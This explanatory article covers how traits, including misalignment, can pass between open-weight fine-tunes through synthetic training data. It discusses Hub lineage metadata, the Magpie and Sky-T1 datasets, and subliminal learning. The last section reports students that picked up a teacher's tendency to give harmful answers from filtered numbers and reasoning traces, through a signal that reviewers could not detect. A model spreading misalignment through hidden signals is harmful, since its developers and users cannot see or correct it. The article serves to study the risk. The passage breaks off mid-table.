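# Accidental spread of traits among open-weight fine-tunes that share a base model

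## How models and training data descend from one another on a model hub

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model writes. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it, train it further and publish the result. Much of this sharing happens on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Two of the best-known model families there are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

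Developers who adapt these models need training text, and another model is often the cheapest source. They may train one Qwen model on text generated by another, and that text may end up on the Hub, where a third developer finds it. If the model that generated the text has a quirk or bad disposition that its maker never noticed, the trait could in principle spread to every model trained on the text, and the makers of those models might not notice it either. This spread would be accidental, unlike data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a trait on purpose.

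### The vocabulary of descent

A base model is the pretrained model whose weights a later model starts from. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights.

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions or computer code. When different people separately fine-tune the same base model, the resulting models are siblings.

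A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter achieves something similar with far fewer numbers. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W*, which has *d* rows and *k* columns, and trains two thin matrices instead, *U* (*d* × *r*) and *V* (*r* × *k*), where *r* is small. The layer then computes with *W* + *UV*. If *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the nearly 16.8 million in *W*. The adapter file is small, but it can't be used without the model it was trained on.

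A developer makes a merge by combining the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average: θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and λ lies between 0 and 1. This tends to work when the models share a base, because only then are weights in the same position similar in function. A quantized copy is the same model stored at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits per weight instead of 16, so it takes up less memory. Quantizing usually means rounding the weights, without new training text.

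A synthetic dataset is training data that a model wrote, wholly or partly. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. A trait here means any measurable behavioural tendency, such as a preference, a verbal habit, or a readiness to give harmful advice.

### One small family

Suppose a laboratory releases a base model called Heron. One developer fine-tunes Heron on conversations about cooking and publishes the result as model A. The conversations accidentally train A to flatter users, and it praises any plan they propose. The developer tests A on recipes and doesn't notice. The same developer then uses A to write 50,000 worked arithmetic problems and uploads them as dataset D. A second developer, who wants a mathematics tutor, fine-tunes Heron on D and publishes the result as model B.

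```
Weights:   Heron  →  A
           Heron  →  B

Data:      A  →  D  →  B
```

The upper part of the diagram is the weight lineage, the record of which model's weights each model started from. A and B are siblings in this lineage. The lower part is the data lineage, the record of which datasets and which models' outputs went into each dataset or model. B descends from A in this lineage, so traits peculiar to A could have reached B even though B's maker never touched A's weights. Someone who looked only at the weight lineage would miss this possibility.

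The two lineages can run through different model families. If the second developer had started from Llama instead of Heron, the data lineage would be the same, but A and B would not share a base model. If a developer trained A itself on D, both lineages of the resulting model would lead back to A.

### Three routes for a trait

The simplest way for a trait to spread is through inherited weights. If someone fine-tunes A itself, the new model starts with A's tendency to flatter, and whether it keeps that tendency depends on how much the additional training changes it. A quantized copy of A will most likely flatter about as much as A does. A merge dilutes A's contribution, and the outcome is harder to predict.

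A trait can also spread through visible content in training text. If A opens its arithmetic solutions by complimenting the brilliance of the question, B learns to do the same. The shared base hardly matters here, since a Llama model could pick up the habit from the same sentences. A person who reads a sample of D can see the compliments, and a filter can delete them.

The remaining route is a hidden statistical signal in text unrelated to the trait. Suppose that D contains only correct arithmetic and no compliments. A still had to choose at each step among many acceptable ways to continue the text, such as which numbers to use in an example, whether to write "so" or "therefore", and when to start a new line. Those choices follow from the same weights that make A a flatterer, and over 50,000 problems those choices could leave a faint pattern that no reader would connect with flattery. Experiments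 with number sequences have shown that students can acquire a teacher's trait from such unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning.

A common base matters for this route. If Heron's weights are θ₀, then A's are θ₀ + δ, where δ is everything that the cooking conversations changed, including the flattery. B also starts at θ₀, and its training pushes it to give high probability to text that A wrote. Adding δ to θ₀ would do this perfectly, because it would turn B into A. B's training may well move it some way in the direction of δ, bringing δ's other effects along. If the student instead starts from a different base, with weights φ₀, adding δ would be meaningless, because the number in a given position plays a different role in each model, and the matrices may not even be the same size. The student can still learn to imitate the arithmetic through some other change, but there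 is no particular reason for that change to bring the flattery with it.

This is only an argument about what to expect. Many different changes to θ₀ would fit the arithmetic in D, some without causing flattery, and only experiments can show which change training produces.

If A and B both flatter, they may have inherited the trait separately from Heron, without D playing any part. The usual check is to train a second copy of Heron as a control, in the same way as B except that its arithmetic data comes from a teacher that does not flatter. Only a difference between B and the control counts as evidence that the trait came through the data.

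### What the Hub records

Each model on the Hub can have a model card, a documentation page stored as a text file with a block of structured metadata at its head. For B, the lines that matter would look like this:

```
base_model: heron-lab/heron
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- cook-dev/arithmetic-50k
```

The `base_model` field holds the Hub identifier of the model the derivative started from, or a list of identifiers if the derivative is a merge. The `base_model_relation` field holds the kind of derivation, which can be adapter, merge, quantized or finetune according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide. The `datasets` field lists the training datasets by their Hub identifiers, and the Hub then links to them from the model's page.

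The uploader is responsible for all three, and can fill in a form on the website, edit the text file directly, or set the values through a Python library. Many of the libraries that connect to the Hub also add some metadata automatically at upload. The uploader may also be a program. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* offers developers a tool that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata. According to the Chinese news article 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), clients that identified themselves as agents created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories (folders that each hold a model, a dataset or an application) in September 2026.

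When `base_model` lists a parent, the Hub infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized copy or a fine-tune, and the uploader can override the guess. The inference that Hugging Face documents does not identify the parent, so it can't work if the uploader leaves `base_model` empty.

Even a complete model card may not name the pretrained ancestor. Its `base_model` field holds whatever model the developer started from, which may itself be a derivative rather than a base model as defined above. The guide's example is Zephyr-7B-beta, a fine-tune of Mistral's 7B model. To find that ancestor, a reader has to follow the field from card to card, which fails if any card leaves it blank.

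Data lineage is harder to trace. The `datasets` field on B's card links only to D. The guide describes no field for the model that wrote the training text, so A's name will appear only if the maker of D chose to put it on the dataset's page. If B's developer generated the text privately and never uploaded it, there is no dataset to link to. Researchers can use the Hub's records to measure how often uploaders fill in these fields.

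### How large the families are

Qwen is now the largest language-model family by most counts. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on the Hub in its August 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the total for Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 and 32,000 derivatives respectively. Google's models had 82,506. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. At that pace, the total would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with the "more than 170,000" that 凤凰网 cites from Hugging Face's autumn report.

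These numbers depend heavily on what is counted. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba claims over 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Part of the difficulty is that tracing a model's ancestry requires following the parent listed on each model card. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train builds of other people's models, many of them Qwen. A developer who fine-tunes one of those Qwen builds can correctly list Unsloth's repository as the parent, and a count that stops at the immediate parent will then miss the Qwen ancestor.

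The kind of derivative matters more to the spread of traits than the total number, because a quantized copy is not trained on new text and can acquire a trait only through the weights it copies. An undated table on the Hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, divides a slightly smaller Qwen total of 134,553 into 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 quantized copies and 1,761 others. By those figures, more than nine in ten Qwen derivatives had some training of their own and so could have learned from a teacher model. The table is only a rough guide, because it has no documentation, it lists zero merges for every organisation, which is very unlikely to be correct, and its count of 38,818 Meta derivatives matches neither of the August figures. It also doesn't record what the adapters and fine-tunes were trained on, so it can't be used to estimate how many learned from text generated by a related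 model.

Models in the same family also do not all share a base in the sense that the hidden route may require. According to the same table, people have made derivatives of 271 distinct Qwen models and 72 Meta models. Some of these models are fine-tunes of one another, while others come from separate pretraining runs and have entirely different weights. Two models with "Qwen" in their names may share a base, or they may be no more closely related, for this purpose, than a Qwen and a Llama.

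Use is also very uneven. The Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models in the first seven months of 2026, but 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the August report. Most fine-tunes are therefore unlikely to pass their traits to other models. A trait has a real chance of spreading only if it is in one of the few widely used models or in a widely used training dataset. Not all of these come from large companies. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who quantize and adapt base models now decide much of what ordinary users can run.

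### Conditions for unnoticed spread

For a trait to pass by accident from one fine-tune to others through training data, and for nobody to notice, several things have to be true together:

1. **A trait exists.** Some fine-tune has a tendency that its base lacks, and its maker has missed it or thought it harmless.
2. **The model with the trait writes data.** Most fine-tunes only answer users. This one has to serve as a teacher, and its output has to become a dataset.
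3. **Others train on that data.** If the trait is visible in the text, any student will do. If it travels as a hidden signal, the students may also need to share the teacher's base.
4. **The trait survives.** Developers filter synthetic text, mix it with text from other sources and often train the student further afterwards. Enough of the trait has to remain for it to change what the student does.
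5. **Nobody tests for it, or nobody can trace it.** A developer who measures a mathematics tutor on mathematics will not discover that it flatters. One who does discover it still needs the data lineage to learn where it came from. Without that record the developer can repair B, but has no way to warn the other people who trained on D.

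## Magpie and Sky-T1: Llama and Qwen models that wrote training data for their relatives

Developers on the Hub routinely use one open model to write training text for another and publish that text for others to reuse. These are two of the conditions for accidental spread. Magpie is a method for making a chat model write whole conversations, and Sky-T1 is a reasoning model trained on another Qwen model's output. Both are documented well enough to trace the text from teacher to student. The documentation also usually shows whether teacher and student started from the same weights, which may determine whether a hidden signal can pass between them.

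### How a Llama model writes both sides of a conversation

In 2024 Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 chat models, but not the conversations it had trained them on. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models would produce similar conversations with almost no prompt.

A chat model receives each conversation as a single string of text, in which fixed markers show whose turn it is. These markers make up the chat template. For a conversation with one question, the input is

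x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

Here q is the user's question and ⊕ joins pieces of text. T_pre is the marker that opens the user's turn, and T_post closes that turn and opens the assistant's. Normally a person supplies q, and the model continues the text after T_post. Magpie leaves q out:

1. A program gives the model T_pre and nothing else. In its training conversations a user's question came after this marker, so the model writes a question, and the program stops it at the end of the turn.
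2. The program places the question between T_pre and T_post, and the model answers it as it would answer a person.
3. The program saves the question and answer as one training example and starts again from T_pre. The model picks the words of its questions partly at random, so each run usually produces a new one.

Llama 3's questions include a request for a Python program that totals a customer's order and another for advice on handling stress. Nobody gives the model a topic, so its weights influence the subject matter as well as the answers. Xu and colleagues turned off randomness for the answers, so the model always wrote its most probable next word, and its weights determined the whole answer to a given question.

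The method is cheap. At the cloud prices that Xu and colleagues quote, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the 3 million conversations in the Magpie-Air dataset for about $360, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the 1 million in Magpie-Pro for about $1,100. The team later applied the method to Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, and the whole collection grew to more than 11.4 million conversations.

### What the Magpie filters removed

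Xu and colleagues selected 300,000 conversations from each dataset for their main experiments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct graded every question for quality and difficulty. A separate program converted the questions into vectors and measured the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour; a distance of zero meant a duplicate. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, helped remove repetitive answers and refusals. For Magpie-Air, an answer also had to score higher than the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same question. From the conversations that passed, the team kept those with the longest answers.

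These filters screen for bad writing, so a quirk in a well-written answer would pass. The graders were also close relatives of the teacher, since the reward model was built on Llama 3. Xu and colleagues knew that models may favour their own output, so they had Qwen2-7B-Instruct grade the Magpie-Air questions again, and it rated them even more highly. This suggests the questions were good, but the regrade did not test for unusual traits in the answers.

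Keeping the longest answers probably also taught the students to write longer ones. Xu and colleagues measured the students with AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a student's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Filtering Magpie-Pro raised the student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.2% to 29.5%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 21.7% to 25.1%, about half the uncorrected gain, which suggests that longer answers accounted for the rest.

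Xu and colleagues also ran Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, over both datasets, and it flagged less than 1% of each. Most of the flagged material was specialised advice, such as medical or financial recommendations, which made up 0.64% of Magpie-Air and 0.45% of Magpie-Pro. The team says its filters can remove harmful examples, but none of the eight filtering metrics it offers measures harm directly.

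### What the Llama 3 students learned

The main student was Llama-3-8B, before any chat training. It won 25.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, after training on filtered Magpie-Pro, and 22.7% after training on Magpie-Air. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 10 million examples and then on human preferences, won 22.9%. Llama-3-8B won only 8.3% after training on UltraChat, a popular dataset generated by ChatGPT.

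The students were weaker on other tests. Meta's model won more comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, and solved 72% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 48% for the Magpie-Pro student. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a less favourable retest, mainly using the newer GPT-4o as the judge, in which the Magpie-Pro student scored 24.1% on the length-corrected measure and Meta's model scored 28.4%. Even so, one published dataset had taken a raw pretrained model most of the way to the performance of a commercial chat model, which gives other developers a strong reason to use it.

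Unlike most creators of such datasets, Xu and colleagues did test a student for some unwanted behaviour. They compared the Magpie-Pro student with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TrustLLM, a collection of tests for safety, fairness, ethics, privacy and robustness:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Magpie-Pro student |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses attempts to bypass its safety training | 93% | 80% |
| Refuses requests for harmful help | 85% | 80% |
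| Recognises stereotypes correctly | 49% | 40% |
| Judges everyday social conduct correctly | 94% | 63% |
| Refuses direct requests for private information | 33% | 71% |

The student refused fewer dangerous requests than Meta's model but guarded private information better. These differences don't show that a trait passed from teacher to student, because the team did not run the same tests on the teacher, the 70B model, and there was no control student. A simpler explanation for the lower refusal rates is that the training data contained few refusals, because very few of the questions were harmful and the filters treated a refusal as a defect. That could have made the student less safe even if the teacher had no bad trait.

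Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the effect of a shared base. Xu and colleagues kept the Magpie-Air questions but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write the answers. The Llama student's length-corrected win rate fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, a drop of about a third, which they call a slight degradation. A Llama student may learn more easily from a Llama teacher, or the Qwen answers may have been worse, since Xu and colleagues rate that model as comparable to the Llama teacher or slightly weaker. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single swap, and the experiment measured the student's skill, not its traits.

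### Sky-T1 and the traces of QwQ

Magpie conversations teach a model how to chat, while the Sky-T1 data teaches it to write out its steps on hard problems, called a reasoning trace, before answering. In late 2024 Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that writes long traces. A few weeks later NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to generate traces for the Sky-T1 data.

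NovaSky's *Sky-T1* recipe starts with problems that have known solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each. NovaSky compared the mathematical answers with the correct ones, ran the code against tests, and threw away the failures. The result included about 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding examples, to which NovaSky added 1,000 science problems and puzzles from an earlier project.

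NovaSky also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the traces into a tidier format, partly because QwQ sometimes put its code in the middle of a trace, where the checking program did not look for it. On one set of coding problems, the rewriting raised the share of QwQ's answers that passed from about 25% to more than 90%.

NovaSky then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that had no training in long reasoning. The run took 19 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $450. The student, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, came close to its teacher on mathematics and slightly passed it on two of the other tests:

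| Test | Student before training | Sky-T1-32B-Preview | Teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium (programming) | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 |

Checking the final answer removes errors but does little to filter out traits. A trace full of compliments to the user would pass as long as the answer was right. GPT-4o-mini's rewriting may matter more, because a hidden signal would lie in the teacher's small choices of wording, and GPT-4o-mini replaced some of those with its own. This could weaken any signal from QwQ, but it also makes GPT-4o-mini a second teacher whose habits could reach the student. NovaSky does not report how much of the wording changed.

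NovaSky reports scores for mathematics, programming and science, but no tests of the teacher or student for unwanted traits. By reading outputs, it did notice that smaller students, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, often repeated themselves. The 32B student produced long outputs, and NovaSky gave its successor, Sky-T1-32B-Flash, additional training to shorten them. The model card text in nielsr's *Improve model card* gives a reduction of up to 57% with no loss of accuracy. The original student presumably learned to write at such length from QwQ's traces, since it did not reason this way before. The length was visible in the data, and long reasoning was part of what NovaSky wanted, but much of the length turned out to be unnecessary.

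### QwQ-LongCoT-130K

Another developer had already published a larger set of QwQ traces in December 2024. According to *Releasing QwQ-LongCoT-130K* (2024), the creator's post on Hugging Face's community blog, about 90,000 of the set's problems came from an existing mathematics collection. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the other 43,000 or so through a variation on Magpie. The standard Magpie method did not work well because QwQ tended to respond to an empty user turn by asking for more details. The developer instead gave QwQ an opening sentence announcing a difficult question in physics, chemistry or another subject, and QwQ then wrote the question.

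QwQ then wrote one answer to each question. The developer deleted answers that contained phrases such as "Sorry" or "As an AI model", repeated sentences excessively, or included Chinese characters, although some Chinese characters may remain. A simple search can find all of these visible habits. The post doesn't describe any check that the answers were correct, which makes the filtering much looser than NovaSky's.

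The record of how the data was made is also incomplete. The developer openly acknowledges forgetting to log which subjects had prompted some of the questions. This loss is small, but it shows that data lineage can disappear by accident.

The first attempt to train a model on the dataset failed, and the developer called the result "embarrassing to share". The developer guessed that the student had learned to make the mistakes that QwQ makes and then corrects in its traces, but admitted having no evidence for this. If the guess is right, this is another case of a student copying visible content that the filter left in. The post does not name the student or its base, so this teacher-student pair can't be classified.

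### Reuse in 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how many models have since been trained on these datasets. A full search of the Hub would count only the models whose makers filled in the `datasets` field. In December 2024 the Hub listed 23 declared fine-tunes of QwQ-32B-Preview, but these inherited QwQ's weights and did not need its text to acquire its traits.

There is clearer evidence that developers have kept using the methods. Magpie-Align, the Magpie team's account on the Hub, maintains a list of datasets that includes Magpie-Ultra, which the data company Argilla produced with the 405B version of Llama 3.1. In January 2025, the company Prime Intellect published NuminaMath-QwQ-CoT-5M, which has more than 5 million rows. In September 2025, the developer Mathias Stenlund updated Icelandic and Norwegian datasets whose titles include "Magpie" and "Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct". Developers also reuse datasets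 to make new ones, and *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) linked 430 datasets through their sources.

A dataset on Hugging Face in August 2026 includes conversations copied from a Magpie collection and lists the teacher, Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, beside each one. This is much better documentation than the Hub requires. If someone later found a bad trait in that teacher, the dataset's users could find and remove the conversations it generated.

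Some newer projects use teachers from outside the open-weight families. Yin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write PiKa, a set of 30,000 difficult questions and answers. A Llama-3-8B model trained on PiKa reached a length-corrected win rate of 32.8%, higher than models trained on Magpie's 300,000 examples. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each question, but a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose which one to keep. This selection could in principle favour answers that reflect the reward model's own traits, even though GPT-4o wrote them all.

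A method from April 2026 still has open models teach their relatives. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use two versions of the teacher to write each answer: the finished chat model, with weights θ₁, and the pretrained model it came from, with weights θ₀. At every step, each possible next word v gets the score

s(v) = log P(v; θ₁) − log P(v; θ₀)

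where P is the probability that a model gives to the word at that point in the text. The program writes the word with the highest score, but considers only words that the chat model itself finds reasonably likely. Suppose that the chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 and "The" a probability of 0.40, while the pretrained model gives them 0.05 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would pick "The" as the most likely word. The new method picks "Sure", because chat training made it six times more likely and left "The" unchanged.

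The method aims to give students what chat training teaches in concentrated form. Ichinose and colleagues tested nine teacher-student combinations, and in all nine the method gave a higher uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary answers did. But the formula treats useful and unwanted changes alike. If chat training had also given the teacher a quirk, the method would favour the words that express it. Ichinose and colleagues did not test for this, and say they did not consider the harmfulness of the answers at all.

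### Shared names and shared weights

Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B have the same family name and chat template but share no weights. Meta pretrained them separately, and the 70B model has 80 layers while the 8B has 32. The card for the Magpie-Pro student, Magpie-Align's *Magpie-Pro Datasets (Llama-3)*, confirms that it started from the 8B model. Magpie-Air is different because its teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is Meta's chat version of the student's base model.

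The Sky-T1 pair also shares weights, since the teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, appears to be a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that NovaSky trained. The Hub's family tree for Zijiaaaaa's *ZijiaTestQwen*, a small fine-tune of QwQ-32B-Preview, runs from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to QwQ-32B-Preview. An uploader entered this metadata, but the sizes match, and the card for Qwen's later release, *QwQ-32B*, describes QwQ as based on Qwen2.5. In the notation of the Heron example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is θ₀, QwQ is θ₀ + δ, and NovaSky trained θ₀ on text from θ₀ + δ.

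Many similar projects use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the teacher. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* is also fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but R1 has a different base, so teacher and student share no weights. The dataset of R1 traces used to train it, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 92,000 recent downloads on the Hub in June 2026.

DeepSeek's name can also obscure a shared base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-32B on R1's output, and Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* identifies the model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. If a developer used R1-Distill-32B to write data for another fine-tune of that Qwen model, teacher and student would share a base model even though only the student's usual short name includes "Qwen".

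MagpieLM, a pair of chat models from the Magpie team, also has a misleading name. The questions in its training data come from the Magpie collection, but Google's Gemma-2-9b-it wrote the answers. Sources differ on the larger student's starting point. Xu and colleagues give it as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the training settings in Magpie-Align's *MagpieLM 8B Chat v0.1* list the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller student started from a 4B model that Nvidia made by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, which shows that models of different sizes can sometimes be related by weights.

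| Training data | Teacher | Student | Same starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Yes |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | No, only the family name |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen1.5-4B and Qwen1.5-7B | No |
| Magpie-Air with new answers | Qwen2-7B-Instruct (answers only) | Llama-3-8B | No for the answers, yes for the questions |
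| MagpieLM data | Gemma-2-9b-it (answers only) | Llama-3.1-8B | No for the answers |
| Sky-T1 data | QwQ-32B-Preview, with rewriting by GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes for QwQ, no for GPT-4o-mini |
| QwQ-LongCoT-130K | QwQ-32B-Preview | Not named | Unknown |
| OpenThoughts-114k | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No |
| PiKa | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5 models | No |
| Contrastive dataset | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Yes |
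| Contrastive dataset | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base | No, only the family name |
| Contrastive dataset | Gemma-3-27b-it | Gemma-3-4b-pt | No, only the family name |

Developers have little practical reason to care about the last column. In tests by Ichinose and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base learned about equally well from ordinary answers by its relative Qwen3-8B and by the larger, unrelated Gemma-3-27b-it. On WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests, it scored 60.2 after training on Qwen3-8B's answers and 60.5 after training on Gemma's. A developer who chooses a teacher by such results will sometimes pick a relative without having considered whether the models are related.

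Ichinose and colleagues also tested whether training on a relative's text moves a student's weights in the direction δ, as the argument from shared weights predicts. They trained several base models, each on answers from its own chat version, and measured the cosine similarity between the student's change in weights and δ. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in exactly the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated directions among billions of weights. For the 7B version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was 0.13 with the finished chat model's ordinary answers and 0.15 with contrastive ones.

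The students moved towards their teachers, though most of their change went in other directions. It is less clear how much of this movement depended on the shared base. The answers were ordinary chat, so the students were learning the same visible skills that had produced δ, and good answers from an unrelated model might have pushed them in a similar direction. The experiment compared two kinds of text from the same teacher, so it can't show how much the shared base mattered. Isolating a hidden signal requires training text with no visible connection to the trait being measured.

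## The number-sequence experiments: traits carried by unrelated data

Lists of numbers are a clean test for hidden signals because they have no visible connection with a model's preferences or values. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained student models on numbers written by related teacher models. The students acquired their teachers' favourite animals and a tendency to give harmful answers. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

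### How the experiment works

The starting model is usually a finished chat model, such as GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and not a raw pretrained one.

1. The researchers give one copy of the starting model a trait. Usually they do this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They can also fine-tune the trait into the model.
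2. They show this teacher a few random numbers and ask it to continue the list. In other versions the teacher writes computer code, or reasoning traces for mathematics problems.
3. A program throws out any answer that is not a plain list of numbers in the requested format. For code and reasoning traces, the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on what remains. This student never sees the system prompt about owls.
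5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" many times and count how often it names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues compare the student with the starting model and with a control student trained on numbers that the starting model wrote without the owl prompt.

### Results with GPT-4.1

The strongest results came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. Students also picked up the preference from code written by the teacher.

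For the misalignment experiment, the team used a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, so a developer could create this trait by accident. The filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave misaligned answers to eight neutral questions almost 10% of the time, according to the news site ECOticias. The starting model gave none, and the control students stayed below 1%.

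The version with reasoning traces is closer to what NovaSky did with Sky-T1. Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer and contained no misaligned reasoning, a stricter filter than NovaSky's, which checked the final answer. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

The team also tried to detect the trait in the data, but neither human readers nor language models asked to classify the text could do so reliably. The order of the numbers appears to matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. If the teacher simply used certain numbers more often, the signal would survive shuffling.

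The effect also depended on the student's base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, and most pairs of different GPT models showed no transfer either. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, where traits passed in both directions, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights. The *Nature* version therefore states the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched)" base models.

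Some traits did not transmit even between identical models. In the comments under the LessWrong version of *Subliminal Learning*, the team reported that it could not transmit "wealth seeking behavior". It also said that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher might come to like other birds.

### Results with an open Qwen model

Cloud and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the students through a rank-8 LoRA adapter, and the results were much less consistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed on for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

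This gap matters for the Hub because the 60% and 10% figures come from closed models that OpenAI fine-tunes by an undisclosed procedure. They can't be used to estimate what would happen between two Qwen fine-tunes.

### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student and teacher need the same starting weights. The theorem makes the earlier argument about Heron precise for a single small step of training. The derivation below follows the form in Zhang and Chen's *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

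As in the Heron example, θ₀ stands for the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ for the teacher's weights. The function f(θ) gives the outputs that the student learns to match, such as a model's score for each possible next number. The matrix J has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight at θ₀.

If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the starting model by

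f(θ₀ + δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jδ

The student begins at θ₀ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + δ)‖²

At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is −Jᵀ[f(θ₀ + δ) − f(θ₀)], or about −JᵀJδ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a step size η > 0 the student's update is

s ≈ ηJᵀJδ

The inner product of the two updates is then

δ · s ≈ ηδᵀJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

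A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless Jδ = 0, meaning the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs. The derivation holds even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait. It also holds if the student matches probabilities instead of raw scores, because this only adds a matrix F between Jᵀ and J, and δᵀJᵀFJδ still can't be negative.

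The theorem covers the update as a whole, but a trait may depend on only part of it. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's training changed its weights by δ = (3, −1). Then Jδ = 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's update is η(1, 2). Its inner product with δ is η(3 − 2) = η, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. But the student's second weight rises even though the teacher's fell. If the teacher flatters users because its second weight fell, the student will flatter them less than before.

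The conclusion is stronger for a trait the teacher was deliberately trained to have. If δ is one gradient step on some objective, then to first order the student's step can't make the student worse on that objective. In the Heron example, B would become no worse overall at predicting A's cooking conversations. Any improvement could come from the recipes rather than the flattery, so the theorem guarantees less about accidental traits than about intended ones.

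### Where real fine-tuning departs from the theorem

Ordinary practice breaks most of the assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student start from identical weights | True of Magpie-Air and Sky-T1, false of Magpie-Pro |
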